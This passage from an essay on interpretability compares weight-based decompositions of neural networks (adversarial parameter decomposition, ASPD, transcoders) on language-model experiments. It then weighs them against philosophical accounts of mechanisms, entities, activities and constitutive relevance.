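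Free removal also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set does so on a second input, a network with both sets should give approximately the right output on both. The lookup table fails this test because its entries interfere with each other. Researchers who hope to explain a whole network one run at a time need a decomposition that passes this test.

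### From attributions to adversarial ablation

Braun and colleagues' first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components, each a vector as large as the network. For each input, it estimates how much every component contributes to the output, using gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as the weights change. It then runs the network with only the k components that have the highest estimates. Training adjusts the components to bring their sum closer to the original weights and the output of the k components closer to the original output. It also penalizes components that take up more layers or more rank-one pieces than necessary.

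They tested the method on three tiny networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first stores many input features in a layer with fewer units, and the method found a component for each feature. The second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads its computations over several layers. The method found the expected mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

This method was hard to use on larger networks. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess k in advance, and the method relied on gradients, which are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and uses "component" for a group of subcomponents that work together. In the later work on language models, the researchers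 found single subcomponents understandable enough that they rarely grouped them.

Stochastic parameter decomposition replaces the attributions with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. If g is 1, removing the component would change the output. If g is 0, we should be able to remove any amount of it. There are too many combinations of removals to measure g directly, so the researchers train a second function to predict it. During training, they multiply each component by a mask:

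m = g + (1 − g) r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of it, and one with g = 0 can keep any amount. The researchers run the network with these weakened components and compare its output with the original. Training reduces both the mismatch and a penalty, the sum of gᵖ over all components, where p is a positive number the researchers choose. The penalty pushes every g towards 0, but if the output depends on a component, a low g makes the mismatch larger. The importance should therefore stay high only where the network uses the component.

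Random masks seldom find the most harmful combination. Bushnaq and colleagues report that, when they trained a decomposition with random masks only, a deliberate search could find masks that gave worse than random output. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes such a search in the training. The search adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible, within the limits set by g, while training adjusts the components and their importance to keep it right. The full loss is:

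L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_sum

The first two terms measure the mismatch under the worst masks the search finds and under random masks. The third penalizes importance, and the last makes the components add up to the weights. Any remaining difference is treated as an extra component that the masks may always remove. The frequency term is new, and it grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a component is important. The researchers had noticed that one rank-one piece sometimes served two unrelated computations, one when it read a positive number and the other when it read a negative one. Splitting such a piece doesn't reduce the importance penalty, but it does reduce the frequency term, because one component that matters on half of all tokens is penalized more than two that each matter on a quarter.

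The function that predicts causal importance in the 2026 method is itself a transformer. Its input is the activations that enter every decomposed matrix, across the whole passage. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the decomposed language model has. The components stay the same from run to run, but researchers still need the activations to know which components are in use. A function this large might also perform some of the computation that researchers attribute to the components. The adversarial masks offer some protection against this, because the output has to be right even when the masks depart from the predicted importance in the worst way the search can find.

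### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back. They allowed up to 38,912 components, and 9,972 of these were alive at the end of training, meaning that their average importance was above a tiny threshold. On average, 205 components mattered on each token, or about 2% of the live ones.

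One measure of how much of the model these components capture is the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. The original model's loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the components switched on and the leftover difference removed, 2.84 under random masks, and 2.94 when only components with an importance above zero remain. The original model needed 27% of its training to do as well as the randomly masked model, and 12% to do as well as the important components alone. The 205 components thus give a recognisable but much weaker version of the model.

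The adversarial test was harder. It measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave the same probability to each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary could score at most about 10.8. A long enough search therefore made the network worse than random guessing, even though the search could fully remove only components marked as unimportant. These components can be removed freely only in the sense that a short search does limited damage.

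The researchers don't want complete robustness either. If a network stores many mechanisms in superposition, the inactive ones each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. A search could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up, although nobody would call those mechanisms important on that input. The researchers therefore test one set of removals on a whole batch of passages at a time, which makes it harder for the search to exploit the noise in a single passage. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to edit the model, but it helps less in deciding whether a component is part of the mechanism, because the answer would depend on what people plan to do with the model.

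### Comparison with transcoders

They also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLP layers at once, and measured how much the loss increased. For the same number of active pieces, weight components increased the loss less under all three ways of counting the pieces. But they had trained the weight components to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to match the activations in each layer. When they trained transcoders on the final output as well, this overall advantage disappeared. The best transcoders increased the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the weight components.

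These transcoders did well only in the conditions they were trained for. Those trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders. Those trained with such errors did badly without them. The researchers infer that this second group had learned to compensate for each other's errors as well as to copy the layers. The weight components gave about the same result in every condition, as we would expect if they are pieces of the layers themselves.

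Transcoders and weight components also differ when researchers make room for more pieces. A larger transcoder tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the transcoder's size. With room for half, twice or four times as many weight components, the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one that gave 9,972). This is the best evidence in the comparison that weight components are parts, since the number of parts in a mechanism shouldn't depend on how much room a researcher leaves for them. Free removal explains the result, because narrow duplicates would interfere with each other when the masks switch them on together, like the extra component we added to W.

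Weight components were not clearly easier to understand. In one test, a language model saw several passages in which a component was important and one in which it wasn't, and had to find the odd one out. After the researchers excluded importance values below 0.1, weight components did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output.

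### Attention across several heads

In an attention layer, each token gets a query and a key, and the layer moves more information from an earlier token to a later one if the earlier token's key matches the later one's query. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and explanations of attention have usually treated these heads as the parts. The model in this study has six heads per layer. A single matrix produces the queries for all six, so a weight component can extend over several heads, and most of the components did.

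In the model's second layer, one query component and one key component were important on almost every token. They match most strongly when the two tokens are close together, and this holds in several heads. Earlier methods would have attributed this behaviour to a "previous token head", and one head does give about 60% of its attention to the token just before. When the researchers removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it. Removing any other query component in the layer had no noticeable effect on this attention. The same query component also matches a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and different heads use this match to attend to earlier tokens at different distances.

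A third example shows that a component can read a large number without affecting the output. One query component reads a large number on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or a similar word comes before the verb, because a query has an effect only when it matches a key, and the two key components it matches respond to those words. In "she is", the component still reads a large number, but the output doesn't depend on it. Together, the query and key components form a crude detector, which sometimes connects a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

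These behaviours are hard to describe in terms of activation features alone, and the transcoder graphs did not explain attention patterns. With weight components, researchers can split the attention between two tokens into contributions from pairs of components, and each contribution also depends on the activations.

### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also made attribution graphs whose nodes are weight components. In one example, the text is `<u,v` and the model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547. They kept only the 158 components that this prediction needs when the search chooses which of the others to weaken.

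Two of these, in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers, had the largest direct effects on the answer. Removing one from the original model lowered the answer's probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then gave other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, a higher probability than the answer. So it still predicted a closing bracket, and the two components mainly determine which kind.

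The information about the opening bracket reaches v through attention. Removing the components that write the second layer's attention output at v reduced the probability to 0.015. Doing the same in the third layer reduced it to 0.02, while the probability of a round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The third layer's queries partly depend on what the second layer's attention wrote at v, so the two layers work partly in sequence.

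A graph can also look much simpler than the mechanism. For the text "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers first looked for the smallest set of components that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found six. Some carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Alone, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the search chose how much of the other components to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. The graph found by taking this test into account had 150 components, and even then the probability was only 0.443. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress the other paths in the network that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have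 this flaw, because researchers have usually tested whether a circuit can produce the behaviour with the rest of the network switched off.

### Changing what a component writes

If a component reads one direction and writes another, changing the direction it writes should have a predictable effect. The model often has to finish emoticons, for instance by writing a bracket after a colon. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced one component's write direction, u, with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would finish its emoticons as surprised faces. They left the direction it reads unchanged. The edit had the intended effect without further training.

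The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a network's weights. Adapters trained on 10 examples changed the model's predictions less than the manual edit did for nearby tokens, but more on other text. Adapters trained on 947 examples were better on both measures. The researchers call the example cherry-picked, since they chose this task because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons. So the edit shows that the description in terms of reading and writing can be correct for a particular component, but not how many of the roughly 10,000 components one could edit so cleanly.

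### The researchers' reservations

Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet their requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist in networks that aren't toys. They knew the toy networks' mechanisms in advance, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's mechanisms to compare with their results. They also think many different decompositions may be equally faithful to the network, which matters for telling real parts from artefacts.

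The researchers are also cautious about how much they have explained. Their attribution graphs show how strongly one component influences another on a particular run, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. That would require describing how components interact at a nonlinearity, which the researchers have only begun to study. They use their measure of simplicity as a proxy for the simplicity of the computation, and they know of no principled measure to replace it. The model is small, and the larger groups of components have had little tuning.

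### Does knowledge in weights have separate parts?

The objection to finding separate parts in the weights is much older than these methods. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether propositions such as "Dogs have fur" were true. It learned 16 of them. They argued that no piece of the network stored any one proposition, because each weight helped to store many propositions and each answer depended on many weights. They also trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights were different throughout, and the two networks shared no identifiable piece that stored what both had learned.

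They were arguing against the everyday idea of belief, in which people can gain or lose a single belief, and can act because of one belief when another would have led to the same action. They thought it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused an answer in their network, and concluded that if minds are like this network, there are no beliefs of the everyday kind. The argument also threatens the view that the parts of a network's mechanism are pieces of its weights, because on their account the stored knowledge has no separate pieces that could cause anything.

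Parameter decomposition offers a reply to Ramsey and his co-authors, who were looking at individual weights. People who decompose weights agree that individual weights don't each have a single function. But a component can involve many weights, and share them with other components, and we can still remove it separately. In Braun and colleagues' toy network, which stores features in superposition, the weights for different features overlap, yet their method recovered a component for each feature. Causal importance also gives meaning to the question that Ramsey and his co-authors thought was meaningless. If two components could each lead to the same answer, we can ask which of them the answer depended on in a particular run.

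The language model results only partly support this reply. Removing the two components in the bracket example had a specific effect, and so did rewriting the emoticon component. But a long search could find ways to ruin the output by weakening components that were supposed to be unimportant. Someone who thinks that knowledge is stored holistically would expect roughly this, although some of the damage may come from noise.

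The components that the researchers describe also deal with pronouns, punctuation and brackets. None of them stores a proposition, and the component that stores "the sky is blue" is a hypothetical example. Weight components would be a natural place to store a fact like "Austin is the capital of Texas", which is hard to locate in a network if its parts are activations. But nobody has yet shown that a language model stores such a fact in a component of its own.

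We also can't tell from these results what happens when a network learns one more fact. Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing each training update in terms of the components, to see whether it strengthens, weakens or modifies existing ones or creates new ones. If learning a single fact added one component and left the others almost unchanged, that would directly answer the argument that Ramsey and his co-authors based on comparing two networks in 1990. If it slightly altered hundreds of components, their argument would apply to components as well as to individual weights.

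## The view that both are parts, with different roles

According to a third view, a mechanism contains both activations and weights, and they have different roles. The activations hold information about the input. The weights pick out some of this information, transform it and write the result into later activations. Research based on either of the other two views also needs both. People who draw attribution graphs use weights to work out how one feature affects another, and people who decompose weights use activations to find out which components matter on a given run.

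Some researchers count both weights and activations as parts without giving them roles. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lets any network component involved in a run count as an entity. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the way a model's activations, the units that represent things in them, "or the transformations applied to them" are organised to produce a behaviour. Definitions this broad suit a field whose members study different things, but they exclude very little. Supporters of the third view also have to explain what weights and activations each contribute.

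### Instructions and memory

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network with a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions, the activations to its memory while it runs, and the network's architecture to the processor that carries out the instructions. We learn little from an instruction such as y = x + 5 unless we know what x and y stand for, which depends on how other instructions use them. Olah argues that, in the same way, we can understand a weight only if we understand the activations it connects.

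The comparison also gives a reason to study weights as well as activations. A network has too many possible inputs for anyone to study one by one. Programmers have the same problem with an unfamiliar program, and they solve it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A network's weights are also such a description, whereas recorded activations cover only the inputs somebody has tried.

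Olah still gives activations priority. He thinks finding understandable features is arguably the central task, because once we have them we can read each weight as a connection between two features. Experience with attribution graphs suggests that reading weights this way is harder than it sounds, since a large weight can connect two features that are never active together. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that methods that split activations into features show which features are present, but not how the network forms them or what effect they have later.

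### Tying components to features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) gives the fullest version of the third view. Its method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), decomposes activations and weights together. The paper uses both because, as we saw with the two ways of splitting W, the weights alone don't show which split to choose. Activations narrow the choice because they show what information is present when the network uses a component and what information comes out.

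Goodfire, the company where Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey work, doesn't expect to need a joint method. It claims that a decomposition of the weights already implies a translation into activation space. The adversarial method uses activations to predict which components matter, but it doesn't require a component to correspond to any feature in them, a requirement that Cao and colleagues add.

An ASPD component reads along a direction v and writes along a direction u, like the weight components we have already met. It also has a gate, g, which in their implementation is either open (1) or closed (0) on each token. The component's contribution is the gate times v · x times u, where v · x is the amount that the component reads from the input x. The contributions add up to an estimate of the matrix's output:

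ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

In the first split of W, the components write along (1, 1) and (1, −1). With both gates open, ŷ is exactly W's output, which for the input (2, 0.1) is (2.1, 1.9). If the second gate closes because its component reads only 0.1, ŷ is (2, 2), which is slightly wrong but needs only one component.

Cao and colleagues define the relation between components and features by intervention. Let aⱼ be the strength of activation feature j. If the feature comes after the matrix, component i has a write effect on it, which is the change in the feature's strength when we close the component's gate:

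write effect = aⱼ − aⱼ(gᵢ ← 0)

If the feature comes before the matrix, the read effect is the change in the gate when we remove the feature:

read effect = gᵢ − gᵢ(aⱼ ← 0)

Suppose W's output has one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). For the input (2, 3), their strengths are 2 and 3. If we close the second component's gate, the output becomes (2, 2) and the strengths become 2 and 0. The second component therefore has a write effect of 3 on the second feature and none on the first.

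### A cheaper objective

Ideally, Cao and colleagues would train the decomposition to minimize the total size of these effects while the components still did what the matrix does. Each component would then depend on, or affect, only a few features. But this would require intervening on every feature-component pair at every training step. Each of their two larger experiments has 36,864 features and 36,864 components, which makes about 1.36 billion pairs.

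They therefore build in the result they would have liked training to find. They use as many features as components and pair them off from the start. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder reads an activation r and produces a list of strengths, of which it keeps an average of 32 per token and sets the rest to zero. Each number on the list is the strength of one feature, and it also opens the gate of one component whenever it is above zero. Training then reduces two errors, averaged over many tokens:

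L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

The first error is the distance between the matrix's true output, y, and the output of the gated components. The second is the distance between r and its reconstruction from the features, r̂, weighted by λ. The first error concerns only the matrix under study. The adversarial method, by contrast, judges components partly by the model's final output, so its training signal has to pass back through every later layer. Cao and colleagues think this is one reason the method is hard to use on deeper models.

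The encoder reads the residual stream near the matrix instead of the matrix's own input. An encoder that reads activations inside a layer can end up with many components that are active on only a few unrelated tokens. The researchers suspect this happens because a layer takes in only part of the information in the residual stream, which leaves the encoder with too little information. They assume that a component tied to a feature the matrix ignores will end up small.

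### Tests on three language models

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the first MLP matrix of the first layer in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They compared ASPD with the adversarial method and with a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of their own method. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens.

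They used four measures. The intruder test is an odd-one-out test like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used, with five passages, so guessing would score 0.2. Overlap is the average share of tokens that two components have in common, and a high value means many components do much the same thing.

For the matching test, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and estimated which autoencoder feature each component affected most. A language model then compared passages for the component with passages for that feature and gave 3 points for similar meanings, 2 for uncertain cases and 1 for different meanings. The reported score is the average number of points minus the average for random pairs, so 0 is chance and 2 is the maximum.

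For the fourth measure, the researchers edited the weights. They picked a feature from the separate autoencoder, found the 1 to 50 components with the strongest estimated effect on it, and subtracted them from the matrix. They then ran the edited model on a million tokens and measured the target feature's share of the total change across all features. They also divided this share by the share they got from subtracting the same number of randomly chosen components.

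| Model | Method | Intruder test | Overlap | Matching | Share of change on target | Compared with random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 4.0% | 3.1× |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 4.9% | 3.0× |
| | Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 1.7% | 0.9× |
| Gemma-2-2B | ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 1.3% | 2.7× |
| | Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.2% | 4.3× |
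| | Adversarial | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.4% | 0.5× |
| Qwen-3-8B | ASPD | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 5.3% | 6.7× |
| | Transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 5.0% | 2.5× |
| | Adversarial | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 2.0% | 0.9× |

ASPD did much better than the adversarial method on the two larger models, where the adversarial components scored at or near chance on the intruder test. Excluding low importance values, which had helped in Bushnaq and colleagues' own experiments, raised the adversarial score on GPT-2 small to 0.53 but left it at 0.22 on Gemma. Adjusting the strength of the sparsity penalty during training didn't help. However, the people who proposed ASPD ran this comparison, and they tested one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of their model together. The results show that the adversarial method is hard to use on large models,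 but they don't rule out that someone could make it work.

The intruder scores, including the 0.62 on Gemma, are also good evidence about the activation features but hardly any about the pieces of weight. A component counts as active when its gate is open, and in ASPD the gate opens when the paired activation feature is present, so the test depends only on the feature. Since the encoder learns to reconstruct activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, we would expect its features to be fairly easy to understand, whatever the component reads or writes.

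The matching test is relevant to the weights, because it concerns what a component writes, and ASPD was not trained using the separate autoencoder. ASPD beat the adversarial method on this test for all three models, but it scored only 0.30 on Gemma, with a margin of error of 0.11. The transcoder did about as well as ASPD, although it is not trained to reconstruct the residual stream. Cao and colleagues' case for grounding weight components in activations would be stronger if ASPD, which has this training, had clearly beaten the transcoder.

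The edits were more precise than random ones, but even in the best case about 95% of the change fell on features other than the target. This is partly because the measure adds up small changes over tens of thousands of features, some of which probably mean nearly the same as the target. On Qwen, ASPD and the transcoder put about the same share of the change on the target (5.3% and 5.0%). ASPD's advantage there comes almost entirely from its random edits, which were much less precise than the transcoder's and so made its ratio to random higher. When the researchers edited for up to 50 target features at once, ASPD on Qwen reached 11.1 times the random share, but still put only 4.4% of the change on the targets.

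### From broadcasters to the news

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each. They used these to trace how several components work together, including in a well-known circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. To find which components influence one another, they multiply two quantities. One is how well the direction that the first component writes matches the direction that the second reads. If the first writes along (1, 1) and the second reads along (1, −1), the match is zero and the first can't influence the second directly. The other is the average amount that the first component contributes on tokens where the second one's gate is open. The match depends only on the trained weights, but the average has to be measured by running the model. Because of the average, the score is zero for components that are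 never active together, even if the weights between them are large.

In the layer-7 MLP, one component of the first weight matrix is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. It reads features in the residual stream that stand for particular news organisations. Its strongest connection is to a component of the second weight matrix, which is active on text about news in general and writes towards later features for things such as papers and tabloids. On the third view, the features and the components are both parts of this mechanism, with the components transforming features for individual broadcasters into features for news in general. We need the features to know what the transformation is about, and the components to know what connects one group of features to the other.

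The evidence for the example is these scores and the passages where the components and features are active. The score also leaves out the nonlinear operation between an MLP's two matrices, which may change how much of the first component's contribution reaches the second. The researchers use the score to rank likely connections, and they tested some of the connections in the indirect-object circuit in other ways, including by editing the weights directly.

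### What the method gives up

ASPD drops two of the demands that Bushnaq and colleagues make: that the components add up to the network's weights, and that we can remove the unimportant ones in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding each demand to the transcoder. Its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the first demand and to 0.22 with the second. Adding the demands to the adversarial method had mixed effects. They didn't test either demand on ASPD. They still think being able to remove unimportant components in any combination has important advantages, but they doubt whether anyone can obtain components that allow it.

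Without these demands, the training loss doesn't rule out components like the third one we added to W, which reads along (2/13, 3/13) and writes along (5, −1). Suppose this component's gate opens only for inputs like (2, 3), and we delete the component from W, as in the editing experiments. The gate is closed on the input (2, 0), so the deletion should make no difference there. But W applies all its weights to every input, so the deletion changes the output from (2, 2) to about (0.46, 2.31). ASPD has far fewer components than training tokens, so it can't give every input its own component. It can still learn components that reproduce the matrix's output when their gates are open but aren't parts of the matrix.

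Strictly speaking, ASPD's components aren't weight components, because they don't add up to the weights. This weakens the method as support for the third view, which counts the weights themselves among the parts. An adversarial component may not be understandable, but together with the leftover difference, the adversarial components do add up to the network. Cao and colleagues measure how understandable and editable their components are, but none of the four measures tests how closely the gated components reproduce the matrix's output.

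The one-to-one pairing is also an assumption. The ideal objective would have allowed a component to read two features, or several components to write to one, if the network worked that way. With the shared code, setting a feature's strength to zero closes the paired component's gate and no other, so each gate depends on a single feature by construction. The pairing determines only when a component is active, and doesn't force the direction v to match the feature's direction. A component paired with a Texas feature could, whenever Texas comes up, read something else that happens to be useful. The matching test would catch this only if the component's output also had an unrelated meaning.

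The decomposition of all of GPT-2 small takes the assumption further. A single encoder sets the gates for the query, key and value matrices of a layer, so the hundredth component of each must be active on the same tokens. Cao and colleagues conclude that components with the same number in these matrices mean the same thing. But finding the same concept in both the queries and the keys of a layer could be a result of the shared encoder rather than a discovery about the network.

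### Two kinds of entity, or an entity and its activity?

The idea that weights and activations need each other resembles a thesis of the new mechanists. Machamer and colleagues call entities and activities "correlatives", meaning that each depends on the other. Kaiser calls this the Interdependency thesis. An entity's properties determine what it can do, and an activity determines what kinds of entities can engage in it. For example, a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor because of their structures and charges, and only molecules with suitable structures and charges can bind in this way.

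Weights do nothing without activations, and later activations wouldn't exist without weights, but this doesn't show that the weights are the entities and the activations are their activities. A neurotransmitter and its receptor also need each other in order to bind, and both are entities. The thesis that entities and activities depend on each other doesn't even establish that they are two distinct categories. Glennan accepts the thesis and thinks it is incompatible with their being distinct.

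Activations also don't fit well as activities, because an activation such as (5, −1) is something the layer produces rather than something it does. The two are easy to confuse because "activation" can also mean the act of activating. When Rabiza lists "ReLU and softmax activations" among a network's activities, alongside convolution and pooling, he means operations, such as turning negative numbers into zero, rather than the numbers they output.

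Cao and colleagues' description fits better if there are two kinds of entity, with activities happening between them. They use nouns for weight components and activation features, and verbs for reading, transforming and writing. Kaiser points out that an entity can take part in an activity actively or passively. When ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, binds to a calcium pump, she regards the ATP as active and the pump as passive. Similarly, when a weight component reads a feature, the component would be active and the feature passive. This would explain what does the transforming, which the activation view left open.

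Their formal definition is less tidy, because it characterises a component by its two directions and its gate together, and they call the result a "context-dependent mechanism" rather than only a matrix. The directions last from run to run, as an entity does, while the gate opens and closes from token to token. The gate seems to help describe when the component acts, so we could say that the directions identify the entity and an open gate marks when it engages in its activity. The Interdependency thesis also does not support pairing each component with a single feature, since in Kaiser's account an activity can involve any number of entities.

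Olah's comparison raises a more serious doubt about what is active. In a computer, the processor changes the memory by following the instructions. If weights are like instructions, then both weights and activations are passive, and the active entity is whatever carries out the arithmetic. Kaiser thinks every activity needs at least one active participant, so a supporter who accepts the comparison would have to add a third item to the list of parts. The supporter could reply that people who study networks describe them only in terms of numbers and arithmetic, and that at this level only the weights are left to transform the activations, since they determine what happens to each one. But the weights do this without changing, and an ion channel that never opened would not normally count as doing anything.

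## Can something that stays fixed during a run be a part?

An ion channel can do its job by staying as it is, so a channel that never opens may be the wrong comparison for weights. Kaiser points out that a nerve cell can produce its voltage pulse only if some channels stay open for a certain time. Ions pass through these channels while the channels don't change. She also mentions natural selection, where an animal's camouflage can matter to the outcome without changing. She concludes that an activity need not involve any change in the things that take part in it. Anyone who rejects this can still say that mechanisms contain states, such as being open, as well as entities and activities.

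A weight component resembles the open channel in that it turns one activation into another on each run that uses it, while its own numbers stay the same. The resemblance is imperfect because the pulse depends on when the channel opens and closes, and a weight has no such timing. But staying fixed during a run is not enough to exclude weights from a mechanism.

### Criteria for entities and activities

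In Kaiser's account, an entity is a material object that lasts, is fairly stable, and has properties that enable it to do things. ATPases, for instance, are proteins that move ions across membranes. They occur in many different mechanisms and keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. To belong to a mechanism, an entity must also take part in an activity, actively or passively, at least once between the mechanism's beginning and end.

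An activity must actually occur and produce change. The reticulum's release of calcium is part of the mechanism for muscle contraction, but its unused ability to release calcium is not.

| Criterion | Activation feature | Weight component |
|---|---|---|
| An entity is a material object | Not obviously: it is a direction and a number | Not obviously: it is a matrix |
| An entity lasts | The direction lasts from run to run, but the strength doesn't | The matrix lasts until somebody trains the network further |
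| An entity has properties that let it do things | Its strength, and a direction that later weights can read | The directions it reads and writes |
| An entity takes part in an activity at least once | On runs where it is present, and perhaps where something suppresses it | On runs where it reads something that matters to the output |
| An entity is fairly stable | Researchers can add the same direction to another run | It does the same arithmetic inside or outside the network |
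| An activity extends over time | The feature is present for part of a run | The component's reading and writing take up part of a run |
| An activity is actual | Only a strength that occurs on a run qualifies | Only a use on a run qualifies, and not the ability to respond to other inputs |
| An activity produces change | The strength affects later layers | The use adds something to later activations |

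Neither column contains only entities or only activities. With the matrix W from earlier, the input (2, 3) gives the feature along (1, 1) a strength of 2. The component that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 1) reads 2 and writes (2, 2). With the input (0, 3), the feature's strength is 0 and the component reads 0. The feature's direction and the component's matrix are the same in both runs, while the feature's strength and the amounts the component reads and writes change. Each candidate therefore has something that stays fixed and something that changes with the input. People who contrast fixed weights with changing activations are comparing the component's matrix with the feature's strength.

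So the distinction between entities and activities also doesn't match the distinction between weights and activations. The direction and the matrix are better candidates for entities because they last. The component's use on a particular input is an activity, and the feature's presence at a certain strength is at least a state, like a channel being open.

The two fixed sides still differ, because the weights determine which directions are features. A plane contains every direction, including (1, 1) and (1, 0.3), whether or not a network uses them. The direction (1, 1) matters in this layer because W writes the first input number along it. If we retrained the layer to write that number along (1, 0), the direction (1, 1) would still exist but would no longer be that feature. So a supporter of the activation view who wants a lasting entity needs the weights to pick it out. The supporter can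 answer that genes also determine the shape of a muscle's filaments, but a muscle doesn't need to use those genes each time it contracts, whereas the network uses its weights on every run.

### Changing the behaviour to see what changes

Kaiser's lists describe what parts are like in general. To find out whether something belongs to a particular mechanism, we need a test of constitutive relevance. The best-known test is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver, who co-wrote the 2000 definition, proposed in 2007. Under this test, an item within a system is part of the mechanism if some change to what the item does would change what the system does, and some change to what the system does would change what the item does.

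Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote one of Craver's examples. Blood flow in the brain increases while a person performs a mental task. If the person can still perform the task when the increase is prevented, the increase isn't part of the mechanism.

Weights pass half of the test. Removing a weight component can change what the network does, as it did in the bracket example. But when we change what the network does by giving it a new input, the weights stay the same. Activation features pass both halves, because editing them changes the answer, and they change when the prompt does.

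Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, say that the test was only ever a sufficient condition. Something that passes both halves is a part, something that fails both is not, and the test doesn't settle the status of anything that passes only one. On this reading, it leaves open whether weights are parts. Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver used the test to exclude things, which he couldn't have done if passing it were merely sufficient.

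If a part must both affect the behaviour and respond to the task, weights are not parts, because they don't respond to the task. But they do affect the behaviour, which the blood flow does not, even though it responds to the task. Excluding weights is therefore harder to justify than excluding the blood flow.

Critics also found a deeper problem with the 2007 test. In an ideal experiment, we change one thing and observe the effect on another. But nobody can change what a whole system does without changing some of its parts at the same time, because the system's behaviour consists of what the parts do. In a network, we can't change a whole run first and then observe the effect on its activations. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" directly changes only the start of the run, and that change causes the later ones.

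### Between the input and the output

Craver and colleagues respond by treating a behaviour as a process with an input and an output. They now say that something is constitutively relevant to the behaviour if it lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen (2014) had already proposed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

They illustrate the revised test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when somebody taps it on the head. To show that a touch-sensitive neuron is part of the mechanism, a biologist would do three experiments:

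- Silence the neuron, tap the worm's head, and find that this alters or prevents the worm's retreat.
- Stimulate the neuron directly and find that the worm backs away.
- Tap the head and find that the neuron fires as the worm backs away.

The neuron's activity must also be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments. Otherwise the results may not be about the same process. For example, a biologist can stimulate the neuron strongly enough to kill it, which brushing the worm with a hair can't do.

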